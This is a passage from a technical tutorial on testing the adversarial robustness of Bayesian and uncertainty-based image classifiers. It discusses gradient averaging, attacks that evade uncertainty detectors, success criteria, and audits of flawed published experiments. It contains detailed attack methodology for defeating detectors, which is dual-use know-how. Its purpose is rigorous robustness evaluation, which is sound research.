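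A tester can also measure the noise beforehand by computing two separate averages of $n$ gradients at the same image and counting the components whose signs match. In the example with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, two single draws would agree on 51% of components, two averages of ten on 61% and two averages of 40 on 82%. Agreement close to 50% means the steps are almost random. The noise can change as the image moves, so the measurement is worth repeating late in the attack. The tester can then try several ways of dividing the same number of passes between samples and steps on a few images, tuning the step size separately for each, and then increase the total until accuracy stops falling.

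### A cheaper attack on the average network

The attacker can average the weights instead of averaging many gradients. *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank and colleagues, 2020) does this by attacking one ordinary network whose weights are the posterior means. This network isn't random, so each gradient takes a single pass.

They tested this on two small Bayesian networks trained with variational inference, one for MNIST and one for FashionMNIST. They used one-step FGSM with a loss on the logits, because the networks were often so confident that the cross-entropy had no usable gradient. They then classified each attacked image with fifty posterior samples. On MNIST, the attack on the mean network was about as strong as FGSM averaged over five draws and took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. On FashionMNIST, it matched FGSM averaged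 over seven draws and took 107 milliseconds instead of 700.

To see why it worked, Däubener and colleagues compared the mean network's gradient on MNIST, and gradients averaged over one, five and ten draws, with an average over 100 draws. The mean network's gradient had the same sign as the 100-draw average on about 70% of components, a higher share than any of the smaller averages. This suggests that the gradients are about as noisy as those in the 800-pass example, where an average of ten draws has the right sign 74% of the time.

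The shortcut stopped working when they ran PGD on the mean network. The attack found weaknesses that the sampled networks did not share, and it did worse overall. Ordinary PGD with new posterior samples at each step was stronger once it used five samples per step, but it was far slower. Däubener and colleagues suggest that taking one new sample at each of ten steps works much like averaging ten samples, so steps can again substitute for samples.

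The mean network is therefore useful for a quick check, or as a starting point for a longer attack on the real defence. If an attack on the mean network fails, that is little evidence that the defence is robust. The method also requires the average weights to form a sensible network, which is plausible when the posterior is a single Gaussian around one solution. It makes no sense for a deep ensemble, because the members may have learnt the same features in different parts of the network, and averaging their weights would then destroy those features.

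### When to count an attack as successful

Suppose a random defence mislabels a certain clean image 5% of the time. An attack runs for 80 steps, checks the label on a new draw after each one and stops at the first error. Even if the attack never changes the image, it will report success with probability

$$1-0.95^{80}\approx 98\%$$

This mistake makes a defence look weaker than it is, whereas the errors above mostly make it look stronger. It can happen in ready-made software. Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack's mode for random defences on their Imagenette defence. AutoAttack counts an image as broken after a single error, and by that count accuracy fell from 89.0% to 83.8%. When they classified the same attacked images again with new random draws, accuracy was 88.6%, so nearly all of the attack's apparent success had been luck. The standard mode reported 77.3%, and new draws gave 85.5%.

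Hill and colleagues address this by defining the defence's answer as the label it would give after averaging over infinitely many draws. That answer isn't random, and a large sample can approximate it closely. In their experiments, many images got varying labels with about 10 draws but consistently got the correct label with about 150. At every step, their attack checks the label from the 15 draws it uses for the gradient. If that label is wrong, it classifies the image again with 150 draws and counts a success only if the second label is wrong too. This takes much less computation than using 150 draws at every step.

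The second check greatly reduces false successes but does not remove them, because the attack can repeat it many times. Hill and colleagues ran five restarts with 51 checks each, or up to 255 checks per image. Suppose an average of 15 draws mislabels an image 20% of the time. If the noise is Gaussian, an average of 150 would mislabel it about 0.4% of the time. Over 255 checks with independent draws, there would be an 18% chance that both averages mislabel the image in the same check at least once. Hill and colleagues suspect that some of the successes in their longest runs came from leftover randomness.

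It is safest to score an attacked image only after the search has finished, using random draws that played no part in choosing the image. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by scoring each image in ten new runs and reporting the average accuracy. If a tester uses new draws to pick the best of several candidates, those draws are part of the search, and the chosen image needs to be scored with another set.

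The final score should use as many members per prediction as the real defence does. This matters especially for an uncertainty defence, because a small sample understates disagreement. The variance score that Feinman and colleagues used for dropout is, on average, only $(M-1)/M$ of the true variance with $M$ members, which is half for two members and 98% for fifty. Scoring with too few members would therefore accept inputs that the real defence rejects.

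If an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly and needs only one error, the definition of success should include the number of attempts, and the tester should give clean inputs the same number. An attacked image that fools the system 5% of the time will do so at least once in 20 attempts with probability 64%. A clean image that the system mislabels 1% of the time would reach 18% without any attack, so the attack accounts for only the difference between the two.

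When a defence can refuse to answer, a successful attack also needs the wrong label and the low uncertainty score to occur in the same prediction. If an image gets a wrong label in 60% of new runs and a score below the threshold in 60%, both could occur together in anywhere from 20% to 60% of runs, so the tester has to count those runs directly.

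## Divide the steps between the label and the uncertainty

To cause a confident error, an attacker has to change the label and keep the uncertainty score below the threshold, within one perturbation radius and a limited number of steps. These aims usually conflict early in the attack. An attack that combines them badly can end with an input that the defence classifies correctly and confidently, which makes the defence look robust.

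### Why the aims conflict

Suppose a two-class defence gives the right class a probability of 99%, so its total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.08 bits. The attacker wants it to give the wrong class 99%, which has the same entropy. To get there, the prediction has to pass through 50/50, where entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit. Mutual information often rises there too, because the members rarely change their answers at the same point.

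An attack that stops soon after the label changes therefore leaves the input where the defence is least certain. This may be why early tests of uncertainty defences looked promising. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) reports that the uncertainty of Bayesian networks rose with the strength of an FGSM attack, and suggests that uncertainty could therefore be used to detect attacks. In Feinman's results on dropout, the uncertainty usually fell when the attack continued past the boundary.

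If continuing the label attack lowers the uncertainty anyway, it may seem unnecessary to attack the uncertainty at all. With two classes and total uncertainty as the score, it is. With three or more classes, the label loss can't distinguish some outcomes that the defence treats very differently:

| Right class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Label loss | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
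| 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 3.9 | 1.11 bits |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.22 bits |

The cross-entropy depends only on the 0.02, so it is the same in both rows. A defence with a threshold of 0.5 bits would refuse the input in the top row and give a wrong answer in the bottom one. The attacker needs a way to move from the top row to the bottom one.

### A weighted sum

The obvious way to combine the aims is to maximise the label loss minus $\lambda$ times the uncertainty, where $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. The two-class case shows what can go wrong. Let $z$ be the amount by which the right class's logit exceeds the wrong one's, so that the right class has probability $p=\sigma(z)$. With entropy in natural units, the slope of the combined objective is

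$$\frac{d}{dz}\big(-\ln p-\lambda H\big)=(1-p)(\lambda z p-1)$$

The attacker needs $z$ to fall, so the slope must be negative, which requires $\lambda z p<1$. With $\lambda=1$, this fails whenever the defence gives the right class a probability above about 78%, and the attack then makes the defence *more* confident in the right answer. For an input that starts at 99%, $\lambda$ has to be below 0.22, and for one that starts at 99.99%, below 0.11. Once the predicted label is wrong, $z$ is negative and any positive $\lambda$ works.

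*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for detectors in general. The weight has to suit both the beginning and the end of the attack, and in the worst case no single value does. Typically, the attack uses the permitted change to satisfy one condition by a wide margin while the other remains unmet, which the paper calls "perturbation waste".

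To see how much the combination matters, suppose each step moves $z$ by 0.1 in the direction that improves the attack's objective, and the attacker has 80 steps. The table gives the defence's final answer and its confidence for two starting points.

| Attack | Starts at 88% right | Starts at 99% right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 steps on the label | Wrong, 99.8% | Wrong, 96.8% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda=1$ | Right, over 99.9% | Right, over 99.9% |
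| Weighted sum, $\lambda=0.1$ | Wrong, 99.8% | Wrong, 96.8% |
| 40 steps on the label, then 40 on the entropy | Wrong, 99.8% | Right, 99.0% |
| Label until it changes, then entropy | Wrong, 99.8% | Wrong, 96.8% |

The fourth attack fails on the harder input because 40 steps don't reach the boundary. They lower the probability of the correct class to 64%, and the entropy steps then raise it back to 99%.

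A weighted sum can still work if the tester tunes the weight, and some combined losses avoid the difficulty. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that was a second neural network trained to tell adversarial images from natural ones. They added an extra output to the classifier's logits $Z_F$:

$$G(x)_{N+1}=\big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

$Z_D$ is the detector's raw score, which is positive when it flags the image. The extra output is then the largest exactly when the detector flags the image, provided the largest logit is positive. The attack's loss compares the attacker's chosen class only with its strongest rival, so the detector affects the gradient only when "detected" is that rival. On MNIST this attack always succeeded, with an average distance of 2.31, compared with 2.05 when attacking the classifier alone. The same idea failed against dropout uncertainty because that score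 varies over too many orders of magnitude.

### A limit on the uncertainty

Another option is to treat the uncertainty as a constraint. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, had found that even simple uncertainty thresholds on Gaussian processes rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for the smallest change that would get past such a threshold:

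$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95,\quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta)\le\text{uncertainty}(x)$$

The confidence here is in the wrong class. The attacker can use the limit on uncertainty without knowing the threshold $\tau$, because if the defence accepts the clean input, it also accepts the altered one. An attacker who knows $\tau$ can use it as the limit instead, which is looser for any clean input the defence accepts.

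Grosse and colleagues attacked Gaussian processes because the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes too abruptly for their optimiser. They used five two-class tasks: spam filtering, two pairs of digits and two pairs of clothing items. The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often stopped at about 0.948, just short of the target.

The limit on uncertainty added very little to the size of the change the attacker needed. On the task of telling 3 from 8, the average change was 0.029 without the limit and 0.030 with it. For 1 against 9 it was 0.053 either way, and for spam it rose from 0.006 to 0.008. The two-class calculation suggests this result, since an attack that makes the wrong answer confident has already done most of what is needed to meet the limit. The results are weaker evidence about problems with many classes.

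They then gave the altered inputs to Bayesian neural networks, which misclassified many of them with high confidence and low variance. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network with Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred less well, and the Bayesian networks were usually uncertain about the ones they misclassified. This comparison changes both the attack and the model it was computed on, so it doesn't show that the limit on uncertainty made the difference. The confident errors were still early evidence that an attacker could defeat Bayesian uncertainty without access to the network.

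### Switching between gradients

Bryniarski and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by following only one gradient at each step. Their *selective* attack follows the gradient of the label loss until the model predicts a wrong label (or, in a targeted attack, the target label), then follows the gradient of the detector's score. If a later step reverses the label change, the attack returns to the label loss. The division of steps between the two therefore varies by input.

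Switching can waste steps if the two gradients point in opposite directions, because each step then undoes the last. Their *orthogonal* attack removes from the gradient it is following the part that would change the other quantity. When it is working on the label loss $L$, the direction is

$$\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla s}{\|\nabla s\|^2}\,\nabla s$$

where $s$ is the detector's score. (The formula printed in the paper, read in the usual notation, would only rescale $\nabla L$; this version matches the description in words.) A small step in this direction leaves $s$ almost unchanged.

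They tested the orthogonal attack on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken, and the selective attack on three of them. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded at a radius of 0.01, with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images.

| Detector | Original paper's best attack | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (planted weaknesses that lure attacks) | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
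| Dense Layer Analysis (internal activations) | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency (disagreement between two networks) | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis (statistics of neighbouring pixels) | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

At the more usual radius of 0.031, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. At the smaller radius, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal attack against Dense Layer Analysis. But against the honeypot with a much stricter threshold, which flags half of all clean images, the selective attack succeeded 50.5% of the time and the orthogonal attack 93%. They compare their results with the original papers' attacks and not with a well-tuned weighted sum, so part of the improvement may come from better optimisation generally.

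The orthogonal attack can fail completely on a detector that uses a predictive distribution, which none of the four detectors does. If a two-class defence scores total uncertainty, the loss on the averaged prediction and the entropy are both functions of a single averaged probability. Their gradients lie along the same line, so removing the component of one along the other leaves only rounding errors. With more classes, the gradients overlap only partly, but removing the overlap may still discard much of the useful direction.

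Taking the sign of a step can also make it change $s$ when it was meant not to. If $\nabla s=(1,2)$, moving along $(2,-1)$ leaves $s$ unchanged to first order, but moving along its sign, $(1,-1)$, lowers $s$. The selective attack avoids both problems, but on a randomised defence its switch depends on a noisy label and may flip back and forth near the boundary. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

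### Consecutive stages and PGD+

The attacker can also finish pursuing one aim before starting the other. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) does this within the label loss, for cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest. Its attack first targets the highest wrong logit and the correct class's logit separately, restarting as it alternates between them, and then targets their difference. Another version targets each wrong class in turn and keeps the strongest result.

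PGD+, which Feng and colleagues designed for Bayesian networks, divides its steps between the label and the uncertainty:

1. **Label stage.** Take 40 PGD steps that raise the loss of the averaged prediction, using the network's own answer to the clean input as the label.
2. **Uncertainty stage.** From the resulting point, take another 40 steps that lower the entropy of the averaged prediction.

Each step averages ten posterior samples, so the whole attack takes 800 gradient passes. The input stays within $\epsilon$ of the *original* image throughout. If the uncertainty stage measured its radius from the label stage's final input, the total change could reach $2\epsilon$, and the test would overstate the attacker's power.

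The order matters because lowering the entropy reinforces the class the network already predicts, which is a wrong class if the label stage succeeded. If the label stage failed, the uncertainty stage reinforces the right class and makes the failure worse, as in the table of 80-step attacks above. PGD+ has no label term in its uncertainty stage to prevent this.

A variant, TransferPGD+, helps when the averaged prediction gives poor gradients. Feng and colleagues built it for Smith and Gal's dropout network for cats and dogs, after noticing that the gradients shrank during a 40-step PGD attack. The label stage attacks a single network with dropout switched off, and the uncertainty stage then takes 40 steps on the real defence, with ten samples per step. At a radius of 10/255, this attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2%. Each label step also needs only one gradient pass instead of ten,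 but Feng and colleagues don't report how many label steps they took, so readers can't calculate the total computation.

### Feng and colleagues' tests

Feng and colleagues tested networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout and two kinds of variational inference. Parameter-space variational inference fits a simple distribution to each weight separately. Function-space variational inference works with the functions that the weights produce, and Feng and colleagues describe it as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates. The radii were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

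All four Bayesian methods failed to preserve accuracy and did no visibly better than ordinary networks. Under 40 steps of PGD on the label, the small Bayesian convolutional networks kept 0.5% to 0.7% accuracy on MNIST and 5.4% to 6.7% on FashionMNIST, while ordinary networks of the same design kept 1.1% and 8.0%. On CIFAR-10, where all the networks were ResNet-18s, the Bayesian ones kept 4.2% to 5.3% and the ordinary one 4.7%. At smaller radii, accuracy depended heavily on random seeds and training settings, but the Bayesian networks still had no clear advantage.

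To test whether uncertainty could help detect the attacks, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and computed average selective accuracy. This score runs from about 15.3% for a completely fooled detector to 84.7% for a perfect one, and random rejection gives 50%. The right-hand column of the table below gives the scores from their test on unfamiliar images, where they used all 40 steps to lower the uncertainty.

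| Dataset and method | Label only, 40 steps | PGD+, 80 steps | Unfamiliar images, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Parameter-space | 35.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Function-space | 38.8% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| **FashionMNIST** | | | |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 47.7% | 41.3% | 45.1% |
| Dropout | 31.9% | 28.9% | 21.4% |
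| Parameter-space | 30.7% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Function-space | 30.9% | 24.2% | 15.2% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Dropout | 22.9% | 19.7% | 15.3% |
| Parameter-space | 19.8% | 19.9% | 15.3% |
| Function-space | 20.8% | 20.1% | 15.2% |

Without an attack, the networks scored between 75% and 84% on the unfamiliar images. After the attack, most scored near the minimum, which is strong evidence that uncertainty alone doesn't protect this use. One-step FGSM was much weaker. On CIFAR-10 it left scores between 73% and 78%, so a tester who used only FGSM would have found almost nothing wrong.

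### How much the uncertainty stage adds

The label attack alone brought ten of the eleven networks below random rejection. This fits the two-class calculation, in which pushing an input far past the boundary also lowers the entropy, without a separate attack on it. PGD+ lowered the score further for nine networks, and the average drop over all eleven was 5.7 points. Much of that average came from the two variational networks on MNIST, and the largest drop was from 38.8% to 17.5% for function-space inference.

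The score rose in two rows. For parameter-space inference on CIFAR-10, it rose from 19.8% to 19.9%, far less than the reported variation. For dropout on MNIST, it rose by 2.7 points, with reported variations of 1.2 and 1.8 on the two scores, so chance could explain that too. But Feng and colleagues also measured the average negative log-likelihood, which is high when a network is confidently wrong. PGD+ raised it in 15 of 16 comparisons, and the exception was this dropout network, so the uncertainty stage may actually have weakened the attack there.

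The score may have risen because some images went back to the right class. Feng and colleagues write that PGD+ lowered the uncertainty of all the adversarial images. If so, and if every label had stayed wrong, the detector would have kept at least as many wrong answers at every rejection rate, and the score could not have risen. Accuracy after the uncertainty stage would settle the question, but they don't report it.

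Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST does not fit the paper's claim that all methods fail and come close to the minimum. Its label accuracy under PGD was 0.6%, but its selective accuracy was 63.2%, so on the whole it was still more uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones. PGD+ reduced its selective accuracy only to 60.2%. On FashionMNIST, the same method's selective accuracy was 41.3%, which is worse than random but much better than the other methods achieved.

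I would not read the 60.2% as proof of robustness.

It comes from one attack, which averaged ten posterior samples at each step. The sampler kept only 100 sets of weights, so an attacker could have used all of them and removed the noise entirely. The paper also gives two clean accuracies for this method on MNIST, 99.3% in the results and about 96% in the description of the training. This leaves some doubt about which network the scores belong to.

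The table can't show that dividing the steps helped, because PGD+ had twice as many steps as the label attack, and some or all of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Feng and colleagues write that PGD+ also beat 80 steps on the label and 80 steps on a linear combination of the two aims, but they give no figures for either. They also don't state the combination's weight, and a bad weight would make almost any alternative look better, as the two-class case shows.

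### Try several allocations

Since no allocation wins everywhere, a tester should run several at the same total cost and combine the results. With 800 gradient passes per attack and ten draws per step, a reasonable set would be:

- 80 steps on the label
- 60 steps on the label, then 20 on the uncertainty
- 40 steps on each, as in PGD+
- 80 steps that switch whenever the label changes, as in the selective attack
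- 80 steps towards the most likely wrong class, which change the label and lower the entropy together

The label-only run serves mainly as a baseline. If it does as well as the other runs, the uncertainty steps add nothing. If it does worse, the difference comes from how the steps were divided, not from the amount of computation. To keep the computation equal, the orthogonal attack gets only about half as many steps, because it computes two gradients at each one.

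The tester then keeps the worst result for each input, not the attack with the worst average. An input near the boundary may need ten label steps and one far from it may need seventy, so different allocations will succeed on different inputs. For robust accuracy with rejection, an input counts as a failure if any run produced a wrong label with an uncertainty score below the threshold. For average selective accuracy, the tester keeps the wrongly labelled version with the lowest uncertainty. If the defence is random, the tester again needs to compute the final score on new draws that were not used to choose the worst results.

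Saving the input at the end of each stage is also useful. The label stage of PGD+ is the same attack as the 40-step PGD in the table, so its result is available without any extra computation. If Feng and colleagues had kept the more damaging of the two versions of each image, the dropout network's score on MNIST could not have risen above 24.6%, apart from random variation.

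## Check for gradient masking and coding errors

An attack on an uncertainty defence can fail because the defence is sound or because the gradients were useless to the attacker. Several claims that Bayesian networks resist attack came from tests with useless gradients, often caused by coding errors. Most of these faults produce signs that a tester can check for with little effort.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

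Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes gradient masking. They call the result obfuscated gradients and distinguish three types:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains a step with no derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** change with each random draw of the defence.
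- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, which makes it behave like an extremely deep network.

An attacker can deal with shattered gradients using BPDA, with the smooth substitute used only for the backward pass, because using it in both directions worked much less well or not at all. EOT deals with stochastic gradients. If a defence repeatedly adjusts its input, the attacker can search over a new variable $z$, with $x=h(z)$, where $h$ produces only inputs that the adjustment leaves unchanged. The gradient then does not have to pass through the repeated steps.

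Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each original paper had set for the attacker.

They also list five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
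|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can search more of the same region |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| Accuracy stays above zero when the radius is unlimited | The attacker could replace the image altogether |
| Random search finds adversarial inputs that gradients miss | Gradients should find them far more efficiently |
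| A much larger radius barely helps the attack | It contains every change that the smaller radius allowed |

Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not catch every case.

Random noise is a particularly useful comparison because it is a weak attack. Suppose a classifier's score is linear in the pixels, with weights $w$. FGSM changes the score by $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, while moving every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random typically changes it by $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. If the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have weights of equal size, FGSM changes the score $\sqrt{784}=28$ times as much as noise typically does. A gradient attack that does worse than noise is therefore getting almost no useful information from its gradients.

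### Why Bayesian gradients might cancel

There is also a theoretical reason to expect small gradients in a Bayesian network. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) assumes that natural images lie on a data manifold with fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A network of unlimited size, trained on unlimited data, has zero loss everywhere on the manifold. The loss is then constant along the manifold, so any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to it.

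The training data do not determine that perpendicular gradient. For any network with gradient $v$, another with gradient $-v$ fits the data equally well. If the prior gives the two networks equal weight, the posterior does too, and their gradients cancel in the posterior average.

For the gradients to cancel, opposite gradients must have equal total probability, so the existence of an opposite network isn't quite enough. The 2020 paper presents the cancellation as a theorem, but *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), by the same six authors, describes that earlier result as a conjecture and proves a version of it. The proof requires an infinitely wide network, independent Gaussian priors on the weights, the exact posterior, and a flat data manifold (a linear subspace). Under these conditions, the average gradient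 of the network's output perpendicular to the manifold is exactly zero at every point on it, however few training examples there are. The gradient along the manifold can still be nonzero unless the network also has almost no loss there.

In this ideal case the protection can be real, and stronger than the theorem requires. An infinitely wide Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process. Take one with the common squared-exponential kernel $K$, which measures the similarity of two inputs and has length scale $\ell$. If the attacker moves $x$ a distance $t$ in a perpendicular direction $v$, its squared distance from every training point $x_i$ grows by $t^2$, so

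$$K(x+tv,x_i)=e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}K(x,x_i)$$

The predicted mean is a weighted sum of these similarities, so it shrinks by the same factor. If the two classes are coded as −1 and +1, the label is the sign of the mean, so no perpendicular change can alter the label. But the prediction becomes less certain, so an attacker could still force a refusal.

### Why trained networks may not be protected

Real images don't lie on a flat manifold. The MNIST training digits span nearly the whole space of possible images, apart from some border pixels that are black in every digit, so the smallest flat subspace containing them has few perpendicular directions to protect. Bortolussi and colleagues don't prove that the result holds approximately on curved manifolds, but they reasonably expect it to, because for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction.

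Variational inference and dropout, which approximate the posterior, may sample only networks near one solution. If those networks share a perpendicular gradient, averaging won't remove it. Both papers state that their results require the true posterior, but that approximations should give some protection in practice.

The theorem also covers the gradient only at points on the manifold. Suppose that at a distance $t$ from the manifold, the averaged margin of the right class over the wrong one is $2-50t^2$. The gradient is zero at the clean image, where $t=0$, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves. At $t=0.01$ the slope is −1, and at $t=0.3$ the margin is −2.5 and the label is wrong. PGD can find this error if it starts from a random point.

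In finite networks the average gradient is small but not zero. Bortolussi and colleagues measured it on a regression problem whose data lie on a straight line in two dimensions. For one setting of the noise, the Bayesian network's average gradient perpendicular to this line fell from 0.056 with 16 hidden units to 0.013 with 512, while an ordinary network's fell from 0.43 to 0.12. These results fit the theory, but PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a tiny gradient with the right signs works as well as a large one. Carbone and colleagues make the same point about FGSM.

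Both papers also show that the averaged gradient on digit and clothing images shrinks as the number of posterior samples increases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging shrinks random noise even when the true gradient isn't zero. If the noise in each component is five times the size of the true gradient, the typical size of the average falls by 78% between one sample and 100, and almost everything left is the true gradient.

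### Warning signs in the first experiments

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 images per network at a radius of 0.1, with 250 posterior samples for each gradient and 15 steps of PGD. They compared the results with those from random noise of the same size. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Dataset and method | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
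| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Noise did more damage than either gradient attack in three of the four rows, and PGD did less damage than FGSM in three. (On MNIST, FGSM and PGD differ by only one and five images.) Carbone and colleagues took the success of noise as confirmation that the gradients vanish and that the gradient attacks are therefore ineffective. But the noise results also show that the radius contains images the networks misclassify, which the gradient attacks missed.

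They also trained more than a thousand networks and found that, among those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the more accurate ones were more robust to FGSM, whereas more accurate ordinary networks are less robust. If more accurate networks also have larger logits, gradient masking could produce the same pattern. The attack strength also differed between training methods, so the plots don't compare the methods fairly.

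### What the audit found

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind these results and two other robustness claims. In Carbone and colleagues' code, they found that the attack averaged the gradients of the members' separate losses, which is weaker than using the gradient of the loss on the members' average prediction. The attack also applied the softmax function twice, and the networks' logits were so large that the gradient was exactly zero for many images.

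The last fault alone could explain why random noise was more effective than FGSM and PGD. Suppose the right class's logit exceeds the others by 200. The gradient of the loss is then about $e^{-200}\approx10^{-87}$, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged, while random noise still alters it. The accuracy of 96% to 97% "under attack" is close to the network's accuracy of about 95% on clean digits.

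Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, corrected the other faults and ran 40 steps of PGD. They then scored the attacked images on the original networks.

| MNIST network | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

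The two results aren't directly comparable, because the retest used a radius of 0.3 and the original paper gives 0.1. The function that Feng and colleagues reprint from the original code defaults to 0.3, so there is some doubt about which radius the first experiments used. The retest shows that the networks fail at the usual MNIST radius, but it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the corrections.

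On FashionMNIST at a radius of 0.1, Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy under PGD with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while Feng's team found 6.7% on their own network, which had a different design. Feng's team also examined code by Wicker and colleagues (2021) that averaged separate gradients and applied softmax twice. They report that these errors gave a robust accuracy of 40% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at the same radius, where a corrected attack would give around 6%. Such errors can therefore hide most of a network's weakness even when the radius doesn't change.

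Feng's team accept the mathematics of the infinite limit and dispute only the experiments. The empirical claim had already spread by then. For instance, *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2020) describes the favourable robustness of Bayesian networks as already shown.

### Later experiments by the original team

Carbone and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. Their code repository now directs readers to updated code and experiments, without mentioning the criticism, and a journal version of the later paper appeared in 2025. The revised MNIST experiments of Bortolussi and colleagues use a radius of 0.1 and networks with one hidden layer of 512 units:

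| Network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |

PGD now does more damage than FGSM in every row, as it should. The result for variational inference is 43 points lower than the one reported in 2020 at the same radius, though for a smaller network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still loses only five points.

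That last result is worth retesting. The attack still averages separate gradients and takes only 15 steps, so 86.4% may be too high. Feng's team broke their networks on MNIST, but at three times this radius, so their finding doesn't contradict it. A corrected attack on the same network at a radius of 0.1 would show whether 86.4% is too high.

Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from queries. Bayesian networks resisted it better than ordinary ones, and those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again did best. This is some evidence against a simple coding error in the gradient. But ZOO estimates the gradient of the same loss, so it also works poorly where that loss is flat.

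### The other two cases

Smith and Gal's test of dropout on photographs of cats and dogs used batch normalisation incorrectly. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal signals using their mean and spread, which should be computed from the current batch of images during training and taken from stored values afterwards. Smith and Gal's code left the layers in training mode and processed clean, adversarial and noisy images in separate batches. The uncertainty score could therefore reflect which batch an image was in, information that would not be available in a real system.

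The noisy comparison images were also wrong. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which left nearly identical images with very low epistemic uncertainty. The network accepted these and rejected both clean and adversarial images, which made the detection curves look too good. The attack also applied softmax twice.

After correcting these faults, Feng's team found that accuracy stayed flat or fell as the system rejected more images, even under the ten-step attack that Smith and Gal had intended to use. Epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. The team measured selective accuracy, so it did not produce a corrected value for the AUC of 0.73 that Smith and Gal reported for mutual information.

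Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a penalty term to the training of Bayesian networks. Their attack relied on a single random member. It also used a PGD step size that Feng's team give as 10,000, although the code they reprint has 100,000. With pixel values between 0 and 1, either step size moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the permitted region at each step, so the attack can't settle on values in between. Feng's team set the step to a tenth of the radius, used 20 members and removed the double softmax.

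The step size can't explain the whole change, because FGSM always takes one step of the full radius. On MNIST at a radius of 0.16, accuracy under FGSM fell from 44.2% to 24.0% after the corrections. At a radius of 0.3, accuracy was already only 3.6% under the faulty PGD attack, and it fell to 0.04% under the corrected one.

### What a second softmax does

Softmax turns a network's logits into probabilities. Standard attack software expects logits and applies softmax inside the loss, but a Bayesian network outputs probabilities that it has already averaged over its members. If the tester passes these to the software unchanged, it treats them as logits:

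$$L_{\text{double}}=-\ln\frac{e^{\bar p_y}}{\sum_k e^{\bar p_k}}$$

Every exponent lies between 0 and 1, which leaves the loss little room to vary. With ten classes, it is lowest when the right class has probability 1 and highest when one wrong class does:

$$\ln(e+9)-1\approx1.46\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln(e+9)\approx2.46$$

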